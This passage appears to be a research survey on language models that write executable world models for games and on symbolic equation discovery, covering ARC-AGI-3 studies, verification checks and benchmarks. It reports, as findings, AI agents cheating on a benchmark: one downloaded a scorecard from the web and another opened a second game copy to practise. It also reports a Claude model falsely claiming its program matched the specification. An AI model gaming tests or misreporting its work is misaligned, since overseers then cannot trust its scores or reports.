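Here pᵢ is the prediction of expert i and θᵢ is its weight. Suppose the player pushes towards a wall and the only possible outcomes are "move" and "stay". A motion rule with weight 1 gives "move" a probability of 0.9, and a wall rule with weight 2 gives it 0.2.

| Outcome | Motion rule, weight 1 | Wall rule, weight 2 | Product | Probability |
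|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 0.9 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.036 | 0.36 |
| Stay | 0.1 | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.064 | 0.64 |

The products add up to 0.1, so dividing by 0.1 turns them into probabilities. If the wall rule had a weight of only 1, the probability of staying would be 0.31, and with a weight of 0 the rule would have no effect. An expert whose condition does not hold gives every outcome the same probability, which cancels in the division.

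The language model writes the experts as deterministic Python, because Piriyakulkij and colleagues found this worked much better than asking for probabilistic code. The system turns each output into a distribution that peaks at the predicted value and leaves a little probability for other values. It then weights the experts to make the recorded play as probable as possible, and deletes those with very low weights. It repeats these steps as new records arrive. The system also learns hard constraints, which rule out physically impossible scenes.

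The agent started from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, or under a minute of play, and then took at most 3,000 steps of its own. In Montezuma's Revenge it collected the first key, worth 100 points, although the demonstration had not earned any points. It did the same in a rearranged level with no demonstration. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses no world model, scored nothing in 20 million steps. The agent was not reliable. In a separate test, its planning succeeded in five of nine attempts with the hard constraints and in two of nine without them.

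The agent did less well at Pong. It lost by about 12 points, compared with 17 for WorldCoder's method and 21 for PPO after 100,000 steps, a common limit in tests of sample efficiency. PPO overtook the agent after more than a million steps and won by 17 points after 20 million.

Splitting the model into rules also affects how easy it is to read. The model for Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines. Each rule may be easy to follow, but to work out a prediction by hand, a reader would have to find every rule that applies and multiply their predictions with the right weights.

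Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, used a similar product in a more random world. Their system, OneLife, learns from a single episode of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies and skeletons. A language model explores the game without rewards. The researchers told it in general terms what such games contain, including hostile creatures and tools to craft, but not the specific rules.

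For every change in the recorded episode, a language model writes a *law* with a precondition and an effect. For example, if the player acts on a stone tile while carrying a pickaxe, one law adds a stone to the inventory. A law enters the product only when its precondition holds, and only for the attributes it predicts, so each observed change adjusts only the weights of the relevant laws. Laws can also conflict. One law keeps skeletons still and another moves them at random, and the fitted weights combine the two into a probability for each position.

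To test OneLife, Khan and colleagues scripted scenarios covering the game's main mechanics. At each step, the model ranked 7 to 11 candidate next states, made up of the true one and false ones, such as a state in which the player has crafted a pickaxe without the materials. The main baseline used the same exploration and laws but fitted the weights with PoE-World's method. OneLife's average ranking of the true state was better than the baseline's in 16 of 23 scenarios. It ranked the true state first 18.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10.8 per cent for the baseline and 8.5 per cent for random guessing.

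The team also used the model to compare two plans in each of three tasks, and the model rated the better plan higher every time. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. In one task, the player could either make a sword before fighting two zombies or fight them at once. The model's estimate for making the sword first was almost exact, but its estimate for fighting at once was two thirds too high.

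### Worlds with hidden information

Lehrach and colleagues give a language model the written rules of a game and some recorded play, and the model translates them into a Python simulator. The model also writes a value function, which estimates how good a position is, and inference functions, which estimate the hidden state, such as cards the planner can't see. Monte Carlo tree search then plays out many simulated games and chooses a move. The simulator lists the legal moves, so the planner can't make an illegal one unless the code is wrong.

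In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), such an inference function takes everything one player has observed and samples a complete history of the game that agrees with it. If a player holds the queen in a game whose only cards are a king, a queen and a jack, the function would sample some histories in which the opponent has the king and others in which the opponent has the jack.

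On a set of new board games, Lehrach's method beat a language model that chose its moves directly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced that advantage on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but also showed that predicting random play accurately does not guarantee good play. The language model reads the rules in advance, so these experiments mainly test how well it translates rules into code, and much less whether it can discover them.

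Curtis and colleagues provide ten human demonstrations for each task. A language model uses these to write four probabilistic programs, for the starting state, the transitions, the observations and the rewards. The system runs each program many times to check whether it can produce the recorded outcomes. If an outcome never appears, the system returns it to the language model as an error to repair. The planner searches over beliefs and favours actions that yield information.

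The method matched or beat every baseline on the tiger problem, a rock-sampling problem and five modified Minigrid tasks. One baseline counted transitions in a table, another copied the demonstrators' actions, and a third asked a language model for each action. The first two failed to generalise because many tasks had far more possible starting states than the demonstrations could cover. A program with a general rule for walls or doors can apply it to layouts that were not in the demonstrations.

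The agent needed both the demonstrations and its own experience. With only the demonstrations, it walked into lava because it had no record that lava was deadly. It often failed to learn to use a key without them, since random actions rarely led to using one. The team also had a Boston Dynamics robot search for an apple in two real rooms. The language model inferred from ten demonstrations what kind of furniture the apple would be on. This made the robot's search more efficient than when it used a belief that spread the probability over the whole room.

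The method depends on seeing the hidden states after each episode, which is rarely possible outside a simulator. Six and colleagues removed this requirement. They score a program by how closely the observations it predicts match the real ones, averaged over the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. On the Minigrid tasks, their results were comparable to the earlier method's.

In *Mind-Studio* (2026), Dong, Zheng and colleagues returned to Atari games, where the same screen can correspond to different internal states. They wanted one complete program that could run without the original game. Their system selects the most informative transitions, such as those in which objects touch, appear or vanish, and records only what changed. A language model then writes a small game in Python from these records and a "skill file", which lists the game's objects, actions and fixed layout. The system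 keeps the candidate program that best predicts records it held back.

To compare models, Dong and colleagues held an action for 8 or 16 frames in both the program and the real game. A prediction counted as correct only if the player ended up on the same pixel. For the actions chosen in Montezuma's Revenge, accuracy was 0.3 per cent with PoE-World and 48.7 per cent with their model. Yet with the same planner, both models reached five of eight subgoals, as did a language model that predicted the positions directly. The team used their own planner throughout because PoE-World's was too slow in their setup, so they compared predictions, not complete agents.

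Across the four games and five planners, 56 pairs of models differed in accuracy. The more accurate model got a better result in 16 pairs, the same result in 28 and a worse one in 12. Individual scores were noisy. In one set of runs on the shooting game Assault, the planner scored 84 with the new program and 21 when it used the real game to look ahead. Better prediction seems to help, but in these experiments it was only weakly related to better results.

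### How large the saving is

The following comparisons give a rough idea of how much experience programs save.

| Experiment | Experience for the program | Experience for the neural method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, Sokoban | 50 actions | Deep reinforcement learning, over 1 million steps | Both learn basic levels |
| Piriyakulkij and colleagues, Pong | Under 1,000 demonstration frames and at most 3,000 steps | PPO, over 1 million steps | PPO overtakes the program |
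| Six and colleagues, Minigrid | 10 demonstrations and 3 episodes | DreamerV3, the same demonstrations and 1,000 episodes | Each leads on some tasks |
| Dainese and colleagues, 18 control tasks | About 10 episodes | Conservative Q-Learning, the same episodes | Program better with discrete actions, worse with continuous ones |

The often-quoted factor of 330 for DreamerV3 is 1,000 episodes divided by 3. Both methods also had the ten demonstrations, so the totals are 1,010 and 13, a factor of about 78. DreamerV3 did better on two tasks, Unlock and Corners, and worse on Lava. The researchers used the smallest version of DreamerV3 and gave it no description of the tasks, while the language model received a paragraph describing each one.

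Conservative Q-Learning, a neural method that learns from recorded play without building a world model, is the only method in the table that had the same amount of data as the program. Compared with it, programs did better where the rules were discrete and worse where the dynamics were continuous.

Programs can also reduce the amount of real-game experience a neural network needs. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues first trained PPO inside their learned model, PPO then needed 200,000 steps in the real game to beat random play, compared with a million without that training.

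All these programs start with a symbolic state that someone else prepared. WorldCoder receives a list of named objects with coordinates, and each door has fields for whether it is open and whether it is locked. Khan and colleagues rewrote Crafter to expose its complete state. The PoE-World researchers had to patch an object detector by hand for their two Atari games. A neural network that learns from pixels has to use part of its training to learn to find the objects. Diamond, one such world model, still generated scenes of players walking through walls after training on almost 100 hours of recorded play, but it was not given a list of walls.

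People supplied other kinds of knowledge too. Khan and colleagues report that PoE-World used more than 30 prompts written for particular game mechanics. They replaced these with a single general prompt. Six and colleagues wrote a new measure of the distance between observations for each family of tasks, though this took only a few lines. Mind-Studio depended heavily on its skill file. Without it, the program that the main language model wrote for Montezuma's Revenge fell from 46 to 24 per cent accuracy on a one-step test.

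### Code or prior knowledge

Tang and colleagues think GPT-4's existing knowledge of Sokoban was almost surely an important reason for their agent's speed. The game dates from 1982, and descriptions of it were probably in the training data. Six and colleagues changed only the language model. On the Lava task, their agent won 10 per cent of episodes with the small Qwen3 14B, 83 per cent with Qwen3.6 Plus and 87 per cent with Claude Opus 4.7. All three wrote their world models as code, so code alone can't explain the saving. The smaller model may have had less knowledge of grid worlds or been worse at programming.

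Prior knowledge was not enough either. A language model with the same knowledge of Sokoban solved only 15 per cent of basic levels when it chose each move itself. On Lava, a program that Qwen3.6 Plus wrote in one attempt, without repairs or further experience, won 8 per cent of episodes. Checking the code against records and revising it raised the win rate by 75 percentage points.

Memorisation cannot explain every success. Dainese and colleagues tested an unpublished variant of a game in which the player must work out which item defeats which monster. GPT-4 Turbo's program had an accuracy of 0.71 and a return of 0.31 after ten calls, and both were perfect after 50. The language model had a written description of the rules, so this shows that it could turn an unfamiliar description into correct code.

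Programs can also be compared with language models that act as the world model themselves, which have the prior knowledge but do not write a program. Li and colleagues report that such models can predict single steps in structured text worlds with about 99 per cent accuracy, after training on 40,000 to 70,000 episodes per world. This comparison is only suggestive, because the worlds differed from those used to test programs and the researchers were not trying to minimise data. In Mind-Studio's tests on Montezuma's Revenge, a language model predicting positions directly was almost always right about standing still but never right about moving left or right. The program was right about those two movements nearly half the time.

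EMPA also learned quickly without a language model, but its designers had built prior knowledge into its rule language. This suggests that much of this speed comes from knowing in advance what kinds of rule to expect, whether from a designer or from training text. Writing each guess as code then makes it precise enough for a few records to refute it.

This only works if the records contain the relevant evidence. In one task that Six and colleagues designed, a gripper moves along a row of three columns and stacks blocks. Their demonstrations came from an optimal solver that never pushed the gripper past the end of the row, so the records didn't show what happens there, and the agent's own play did not reliably reveal it. The agent won 60 per cent of episodes, while the same planner with the true rules won 97 per cent. Given the same request fifty times, the language model wrote an exactly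 correct program in 36 per cent of its replies.

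## Tests of what executable code adds and what passing a check proves

In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) tested what the code itself contributes by keeping the language model and removing the program. The test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize (2026), an organisation unrelated to the research group ARC, launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that each game shows the agent a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a set of legal actions. The agent has to find out by acting which cells form an object, what each action does and how to win, then use what it has learned on harder levels of the same game. At launch, people scored 100 per cent and frontier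 AI scored 0.26 per cent.

The score, *relative human action efficiency*, rewards an agent for completing levels in few actions. About 500 members of the public played the games first. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among players who completed it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. An agent scores 100 if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as this baseline. Actions saved on one level do not make up for actions wasted on another. Since every experiment uses an action, the score measures sample efficiency, but it does not account for how much computing the agent does between actions.

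### Taking the program away

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, May 2026) describes an agent that writes a Python model of each game, checks it against past observations, simplifies it and plans with it. On the 25 public games, the agent scored 58.12 with GPT-5.5 and 41.29 with GPT-5.4. The study could not show which of the four steps mattered.

It did uncover some cheating in earlier versions of the test. One agent had apparently worked out a game's real name and downloaded a scorecard from the web, and another seems to have opened a second copy of the game to practise on. Simpler agents were more likely to cheat, so a comparison under those conditions could have made them look better than they were. Rodionov discarded the affected results and closed the loopholes.

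The July study compared four versions of a simpler agent, all built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The *textual* version keeps a written description of the game in a file. The *executable* version must also maintain a program that models the game and plans moves, but the agent can organise the program in any way. The *simplification* version adds regular prompts telling the agent to replace special cases with shared rules, as an informal substitute for minimising description length. The *verification* version adds replay verification, program templates and testing tools.

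In replay verification, the program must reconstruct the starting state of every recorded attempt, step through the recorded actions and redraw the screen after each one. All 4,096 cells and the game's status (running, won or lost) must match the recording. A second check tests whether the agent's planner can find a winning sequence inside the program for each level already completed. If the agent can't explain some visual detail, it may patch the picture by hand, and the tool then reports a warning. The prompts tell Codex to run these checks after every change to the program, but nothing forces it to.

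Each version played each game once with each of two language models at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 400 playthroughs. The table gives the average scores, with the cost in brackets, measured in millions of output tokens. Rodionov followed OpenAI's prices and counted an input token as a sixth of an output token, or a sixtieth if it was cached.

| Language model, effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
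|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (81) | 33.54 (66) | 30.60 (127) | 39.16 (148) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 (98) | 44.72 (104) | 53.10 (177) | 53.72 (204) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (63) | 51.16 (54) | 58.35 (138) | 65.64 (205) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 (68) | 69.70 (74) | 73.09 (163) | 74.78 (222) |

Compared with textual notes, requiring a program without simplification raised the score by 4 points in one setting and lowered it by 0.6 to 7.7 points in the other three. Adding simplification helped in every setting except the weakest, where constant rewriting may have damaged half-formed models.

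The verification version came first in all four settings, between 2 and 13 points ahead of textual notes. If the four versions were equally good, a given version would come first in all four settings by chance in only 1 of 256 such studies. The advantage is therefore probably real, but it can't be attributed to replay alone, because this version also had a fixed structure and ready-made tools, and Rodionov did not test replay without them.

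Switching to a better language model raised the score with far fewer tokens than adding verification did. At extra high effort, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 with only textual notes added 32 points and used 30 per cent fewer tokens. With GPT-5.5 at that effort, verification then added 2.27 points and used about three times as many tokens.

Each game was played only once, so a margin that small means little. In one game at that setting, the verification version scored 4.76 and the textual version scored 90.56. The verification version scored between 47.62 and 100 on the same game in the other three settings. If it had matched the textual version's score here, its average over the 25 games would have risen by 3.4 points, which is more than its lead.

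The textual version had the same access to Python as the others. It wrote throwaway scripts and could reuse snippets from earlier in the conversation. The study therefore measures what an agent gains from keeping a program as its lasting account of the game, not what it gains from being able to run code.

Rodionov later ran the textual and verification versions with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At extra high effort, verification scored 98.97 and textual notes 92.34, with five levels unsolved. At maximum effort, both completed all 183 levels.

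| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | Score | Actions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual | 95.97 | 10,111 | 31 |
| Verification | 98.77 | 7,758 | 103 |
| Human baseline | 100 | 17,135 | |

The checked program used 23 per cent fewer actions but 3.4 times as many tokens. That is a poor trade in a computer game, where an action uses almost no resources, but it might be a good one for a robot or a chemistry laboratory.

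GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the 25 games were public, so their training data may include the games. The test hid the names of the benchmark and the games, but a model could still recognise a game from its screen.

### Scores on games the models have not seen

ARC Prize tests frontier models on a semi-private set of games. In its standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes from one step to the next. A second set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. The May scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the July scores from Zeng and colleagues, the September scores from ARC Prize, and the December scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

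| Model, 2026 | Standard set-up | Hidden reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, May | 0.43 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.78 | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 81.2 | |

Comparing a code-writing agent only with the standard set-up can give code too much credit. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 on the public games in the standard set-up, and 95.35 when Zeng and colleagues had it write each game as a program, test the program and plan inside it. (They reran at higher effort any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.) But Rodionov's textual agent had scored 92 and 96 on the same games with the same model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits its gain to keeping earlier reasoning and compressing the conversation, neither of which involves a program.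 Much of what Sol lacked in the standard set-up seems to have been memory.

GPT-6 Astra apparently got its near-perfect score without running any code, since ARC Prize mentions a sandbox for code only in a third set-up. But it wrote its notes in a code-like shorthand that it invented for each game, with entries such as `rotate=(49,18)` for the position of a control and `extend8 to3; retract10 to2` for a plan. When it had the sandbox, it wrote actual programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate solvers for navigation, combat and patrols, and a script that checked its predictions against the screen.

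People can read everything a model carries forward in the standard set-up. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points more in the second set-up, with hidden reasoning that even ARC Prize cannot see, which is awkward for the case for readability. Visible memory can still support strong play. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. Using an open-source model on limited hardware, it scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's open competition. Frieder attributes this score to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

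### A program that passed its check and lost

A program that passes replay verification matches all the recorded data but may be wrong about other situations. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Javier Aguilar Martín measured how much such errors hurt play in board games. A language model writes each program by Lehrach's method and repairs it until it reproduces every transition in about 40 games of random play. A planner using the program then plays against an identical planner using the true rules.

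When the games were small and the rules complete, programs that passed the check were also right, or very nearly right, about the positions the planner reached. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín compared the program with the real game in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play.

The problem arises only with a rule that random players rarely trigger and good players often do. Such rules are hard to find. Among the variants of Connect Four that Aguilar Martín tried, every rule with a strong effect on good play also decided at least 12 per cent of random games. Aguilar Martín finally settled on a chess-like game on a five-by-five board, in which a player wins by capturing the enemy general. An added rule gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals survive 100 moves. This rule decided 2.5 per cent of random games and about half of the games between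 planners.

To isolate the effect of this rule, Aguilar Martín wrote a version of the game by hand that omits it and counts games that reach the limit as draws. A planner using this version gains nothing by protecting its lead in pieces as the limit approaches. The version was right about at least 98 per cent of the positions reached in play, and it passes the check at 100 per cent whenever the sampled games happen not to involve the rule. With a draw counted as half a win, the planner using it won 0.404 of 2,400 games, compared with 0.495 for a planner using the true rules in the same conditions. The difference, 0.091, is the *play cost* of the missing rule.

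Programs written by a language model did worse. GPT-5.4 mini was given the rules without the added rule and wrote 20 programs, nine of which passed at 100 per cent. Those nine won 0.345 of their games, a shortfall of 0.154, presumably because they had other small faults. In ten of the other 11 runs, the sample included the added rule, and none of those programs passed. With the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and won 0.471 of their games, which is almost even.

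### The harm law

The chance that a check misses a rule follows from elementary probability. Suppose a random game triggers the rule with probability r, which Aguilar Martín calls its *rarity* (a small number means a rare rule). One game fails to reveal the rule with probability 1 − r, and N independent games all fail with probability (1 − r)^N. If they all fail, the faulty program passes and the planner pays the play cost c. Therefore

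expected harm = c × (1 − r)^N

With a play cost of 0.091, the law gives these values for a rule that decides one random game in 40 and for one that decides one in 1,000:

| Games checked, N | Chance of a miss, r = 0.025 | Expected harm | Chance of a miss, r = 0.001 | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.055 | 0.98 | 0.089 |
| 40 | 0.36 | 0.033 | 0.96 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.90 | 0.082 |
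| 1,000 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.033 |

About 3/r games are needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the rule at least once, which is 120 games for the first rule and 3,000 for the second. Rechecking the same games after each repair does not increase N.

A rule can become much rarer in the check's random games without mattering any less, because the harm from getting it wrong depends on the games planners play. When Aguilar Martín raised the move limit from 30 to 100, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44 to 7 per cent, while the share of planners' games that reached it stayed between 18 and 28 per cent.

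The harm a faulty program does to play is also at most the probability that the planner's search ever queries the program about a position it gets wrong. If two planners use the same random numbers against the same opponent, one with the true rules and one with the faulty program, their games are identical until such a query occurs, so only games that include one can end differently.

Passing N fresh random games puts an upper limit on how often a program is likely to be wrong. A program that made an error in more than a fraction ε of random games would pass all N with a probability below e^(−εN), which is 5 per cent when ε is about 3/N. So, with 95 per cent confidence, a program that passes 40 games is wrong in at most 7.5 per cent of random games, and one that passes 2,000 is wrong in at most 0.15 per cent. This holds only if the games are drawn after the program is finished, so passing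 the same 40 games that were used to repair a program gives no such guarantee.

### Why examples did not restore the missing rule

If the sample never triggers the rule, a program with the rule and a program without it make the same predictions about every record, so we cannot tell from the sample which is correct. A preference for short programs would select the wrong one, because leaving out the rule makes the program shorter.

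More surprisingly, the language models failed to learn the rule even when the sample contained it. Aguilar Martín gave them 54 real transitions that demonstrated the rule and 12 rounds of repair, but their programs stalled at 95.9 per cent accuracy. With 120 examples built from artificial positions, the larger model's accuracy fell to 0.4 per cent as it tried to fit them. When the written rules included this rule, the model coded it correctly on the first attempt.

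A larger test of 120 runs used fresh games for every round of repair, up to about 1,400 games in a run. None of the resulting programs contained the rule. Aguilar Martín then found that the error reports had cut off each message after 200 characters and had never shown the correct values. With that fixed, 12 more runs still produced no program with the rule, though nine of the programs were right about everything else. A few trials with Qwen and Claude models also failed to produce the rule. In one of them, a Claude model was given the mismatches, and its output stated that its program "already matched the specification".

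These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. On ARC-AGI-3, the same GPT-5.4 worked out rules it had not been told, completing 138 of the 183 levels in its best setting. One difference is that the board-game prompts included a set of rules that looked complete, and the models trusted it over the data. That can't be the whole explanation, because withholding the rules altogether produced no passing program for the chess-like game in five attempts. An ARC-AGI-3 agent can also test a guess by trying it, keep notes and work for hours, whereas the board-game models could only revise their code in response to games someone else had chosen.

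### Wrong beliefs that a transition check cannot see

Programs for games with hidden information also contain a function that infers the hidden state, here called the *belief function*. A transition check compares full states before and after an action, so it never calls this function. In the program for the room with the sticking door, rewriting `observe` to reveal the lock would leave every prediction of `step` unchanged, but the agent would then expect to see the lock, which it cannot see.

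Aguilar Martín showed this with a form of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square. A language model told about the hidden square wrote a perfect program. Without that information, its program still scored 100 per cent on transitions, but correctly described what a player sees in only 2 per cent of cases and inferred the right set of hidden states in 18 per cent.

Testing the belief function directly on random games is better, but it can fail in the same way as the transition check. To prove this, Aguilar Martín designed a game called Beacon. Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1, and must make eight safe moves in a row. A wrong move loses at once, and a safe one reveals the mover's type to anyone who knows the rules. In the last round, each player guesses the other's type. Competent players always reach that round, while two random players reach it once in 65,536 games.

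The faulty belief function, also written by hand, is correct until the last round, when it reports the opposite type. It passed all 8,156 checks in 2,000 random games. A player using it then lost all 1,200 games against a player with correct beliefs, whereas two players with correct beliefs would always have drawn. The play cost is exactly one half, and the expected harm under the harm law is 0.485, close to the maximum.

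Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a competent reference planner was enough to expose the error. That planner used the true rules, so it reached the last round, where the check found four mismatches. A planner relying on the faulty program might avoid the positions that would expose the error. In the chess-like game, adding a few games of competent play lowered the accuracy of the program without the rule from 100 to 99.96 per cent. That program would fail a check requiring 100 per cent accuracy but pass one requiring 99.9 per cent.

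A search of Beacon's positions, deepest first, also found the error after checking 17. It was quick because every wrong move ends the game, leaving a single line of play. In most games, the number of positions grows exponentially with depth.

Both remedies need the true rules, which an agent in an unfamiliar world doesn't have. The closest substitute is a tool in Rodionov's May study that runs a plan one real action at a time and stops as soon as the screen differs from the prediction. This tests the program on the path the planner chose. But it finds an error only after the agent has taken the action, and it never tests good plans that the planner rejected because the program was faulty.

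## Equation discovery on problems with known answers

Like the board-game program with the missing rule, an equation can match every record and still be wrong. Researchers can measure how often this happens by generating data from a known formula and checking whether a search recovers it. Most of the methods they test are versions of three algorithms.

### Breeding formulas

Genetic search imitates natural selection. It stores each formula as a tree, with operators at the branches and variables or constants at the tips. The tree for 3 × sin(x) + y has six nodes: +, ×, 3, sin, x and y. The search starts with random trees and repeats four steps:

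1. Draw a few trees at random and copy the one that fits the data best.
2. Change the copy, either by replacing one of its parts (mutation) or by swapping a branch with another tree (crossover).
3. Adjust the constants with an ordinary numerical optimiser.
4. Put the result back into the population in place of an older or weaker tree.

Throughout, the program keeps a list of the most accurate formula found at each size. Suppose the true formula is sin x, the data cover x from 0 to 1, and the search may use only arithmetic. The list might include these entries:

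| Nodes | Formula | Largest error between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 18.8% |
| 3 | 0.914x | 8.6% |
| 9 | x − 0.16x³ | 0.2% |

If the search could also use sines, it would drop the second and third rows, because sin x has only two nodes and no error. The person running the search picks a formula from the list, usually one that is much more accurate than a slightly shorter one.

Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson made this approach famous in 2009 with Eureqa, which found conservation laws in recordings of swinging pendulums. The usual choice today is PySR, a free program that Miles Cranmer described in 2023. It evolves several populations of equations in parallel and simplifies them as it runs.

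### Fitting many terms and deleting most of them

Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) in 2016 for systems that change over time. The user writes a library of candidate terms, and the algorithm looks for a short weighted sum of them that gives the rate of change. This avoids searching over trees.

If a quantity x decays from 10 and we measure it once a second to one decimal place, we can estimate its rate of change at a given reading by subtracting the previous reading from the next and halving the result.

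| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10.0 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Estimated rate | | −1.65 | −1.35 | −1.10 | −0.90 | |

With a library of three terms (a constant, x and x²), ordinary least squares uses all of them:

rate = 0.033 − 0.209x + 0.0005x²

The next step is to delete every term whose coefficient is smaller than a chosen threshold, here 0.05. Only x survives. Fitting again with x alone gives

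rate = −0.201x

The readings came from a quantity that decays at exactly 0.2x, so the first and third terms were fitting the rounding errors. The resulting equation gives a transition function in which the next value of x is the present value minus 0.201x times the time step. In larger problems, the algorithm repeats deleting and refitting until no coefficient falls below the threshold.

The threshold has to suit the units. If someone recorded the same quantity in thousands, the coefficient of x² would be a thousand times larger and SINDy would keep the term, so users normally rescale their data first. A threshold also can't separate spurious terms from real ones with small effects. SINDy can find only terms that are in the library.

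### Asking a language model for the skeleton

LLM-SR, from 2025, has a language model write the form of the equation. The prompt describes the problem and names the variables, and the model replies with a short Python function in which the constants are blanks. For a swinging weight it might propose

acceleration = −p₀ × position − p₁ × velocity + p₂ × sin(p₃ × time)

A numerical optimiser finds values for p₀ to p₃ and measures the error. The best functions so far go into the next prompt, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times. The language model contributes knowledge that genetic search lacks, such as the fact that friction usually depends on velocity.

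SR-Scientist, a later system, is an agent that can analyse the data with code before it proposes an equation. According to *AgenticEvolve* (2026), it fitted fewer problems to within 1 per cent when the analysis tool was removed. The share fell from 63.6 to 35.7 per cent with one language model, and by less with two others. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of dividing the work. The best balance of accuracy, complexity, stability and cost came from letting the language model choose only the variables, operators and depth of the search. PySR then built the formulas, and fixed numerical rules determined which ones were kept.

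### Why the search is hard

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their size. With the four operations of arithmetic and three symbols (x, y and a constant), there are 36 formulas with one operator, 864 with two, about 31 million with five and about 3,000 trillion with ten. Many are duplicates, such as x + y and y + x, but the growth is still exponential without them.

*Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) proved that no fast algorithm can solve every symbolic regression problem unless fast algorithms also exist for a huge family of other problems, and computer scientists believe they don't. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) gave a second proof, which covers more complex formulas such as sin(x² + 2x³). Both proofs concern the worst case, so the equations of physics might still be much easier to find than arbitrary ones,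 because they tend to have helpful properties.

AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, used such properties. One is that the units must match. If the period of a pendulum depends only on its length, its mass and the strength of gravity, then it must be a constant times √(length/gravity), because no other combination comes out in seconds. Another is symmetry. AI Feynman trained a neural network on the data and used it to test, for example, whether adding the same amount to two variables left the answer unchanged. If so, only their difference matters, and one variable can replace the two. By splitting problems up this way, AI Feynman recovered all 100 formulas in a set taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, compared with 71 for Eureqa.

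### Good fits and true formulas

Those formulas became a standard test. In 2021, William La Cava and colleagues released SRBench, a benchmark of 252 datasets, 130 of them generated from known formulas. Most of these formulas come from Feynman's lectures, and the rest come from Steven Strogatz's textbook on dynamical systems.

Such tests can measure whether a formula's predictions are accurate and, separately, whether it is the true formula, perhaps rearranged. On 120 Feynman equations, *SRCO* (2026) found that PySR fitted 43.3 per cent almost perfectly and recovered 36.2 per cent exactly. Operon, another genetic program, fitted 58.2 per cent and recovered 39.8 per cent. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) found a far wider gap for PySR on a set of 12 small formulas. PySR fitted as many as a newer system did, but it recovered only one of the true formulas, while the newer system recovered nine.

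Textbook formulas are a poor test of language models, which may have memorised them. *InsightSR* (2026) reports exact recovery of 95 per cent of the Feynman set with a language model's help, but it is hard to know how much of that was discovery. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's error on Feynman problems dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers.

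Their benchmark, LLM-SRBench, has 239 problems designed to prevent this. They made 111 of the problems by solving a Feynman formula for a different variable. For example, a problem based on kinetic energy, E = ½mv², could ask for the speed, v = √(2E/m). They discarded any problem that a language model could solve without seeing data.

The other 128 problems, called LSR-Synth, mix familiar scientific terms with invented ones. An equation for the rate of a chemical reaction might combine the standard term −kA, where A is a concentration, with an unusual one such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴). GPT-4o proposed the terms and judged whether each combination was new. A numerical solver confirmed that each equation behaved sensibly, and two subject experts checked the result. The problems cover reaction rates, population growth, oscillating objects and the stretching of materials.

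A formula passes the accuracy test if its relative error stays below a limit, such as 1 per cent, on the test data. A language model checks the form by comparing the formula with the true one, ignoring the values of the constants. GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of two of the researchers in 94.6 per cent of 130 cases. At release, the best systems solved 31.5 per cent of the rearranged problems and 28.1 per cent of the synthetic ones.

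Later systems improved greatly in accuracy but much less in recovering the equation's form. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (Yao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) collects the best published results on a 129-problem version of LSR-Synth and adds its own method in the last row.

| Method | Within 1 per cent | True form |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| LLM-SR | 41.1% | 5.4% |
| SR-Scientist | 63.6% | 7.8% |
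| Fixed library, no language model | 77.7% | 19.8% |

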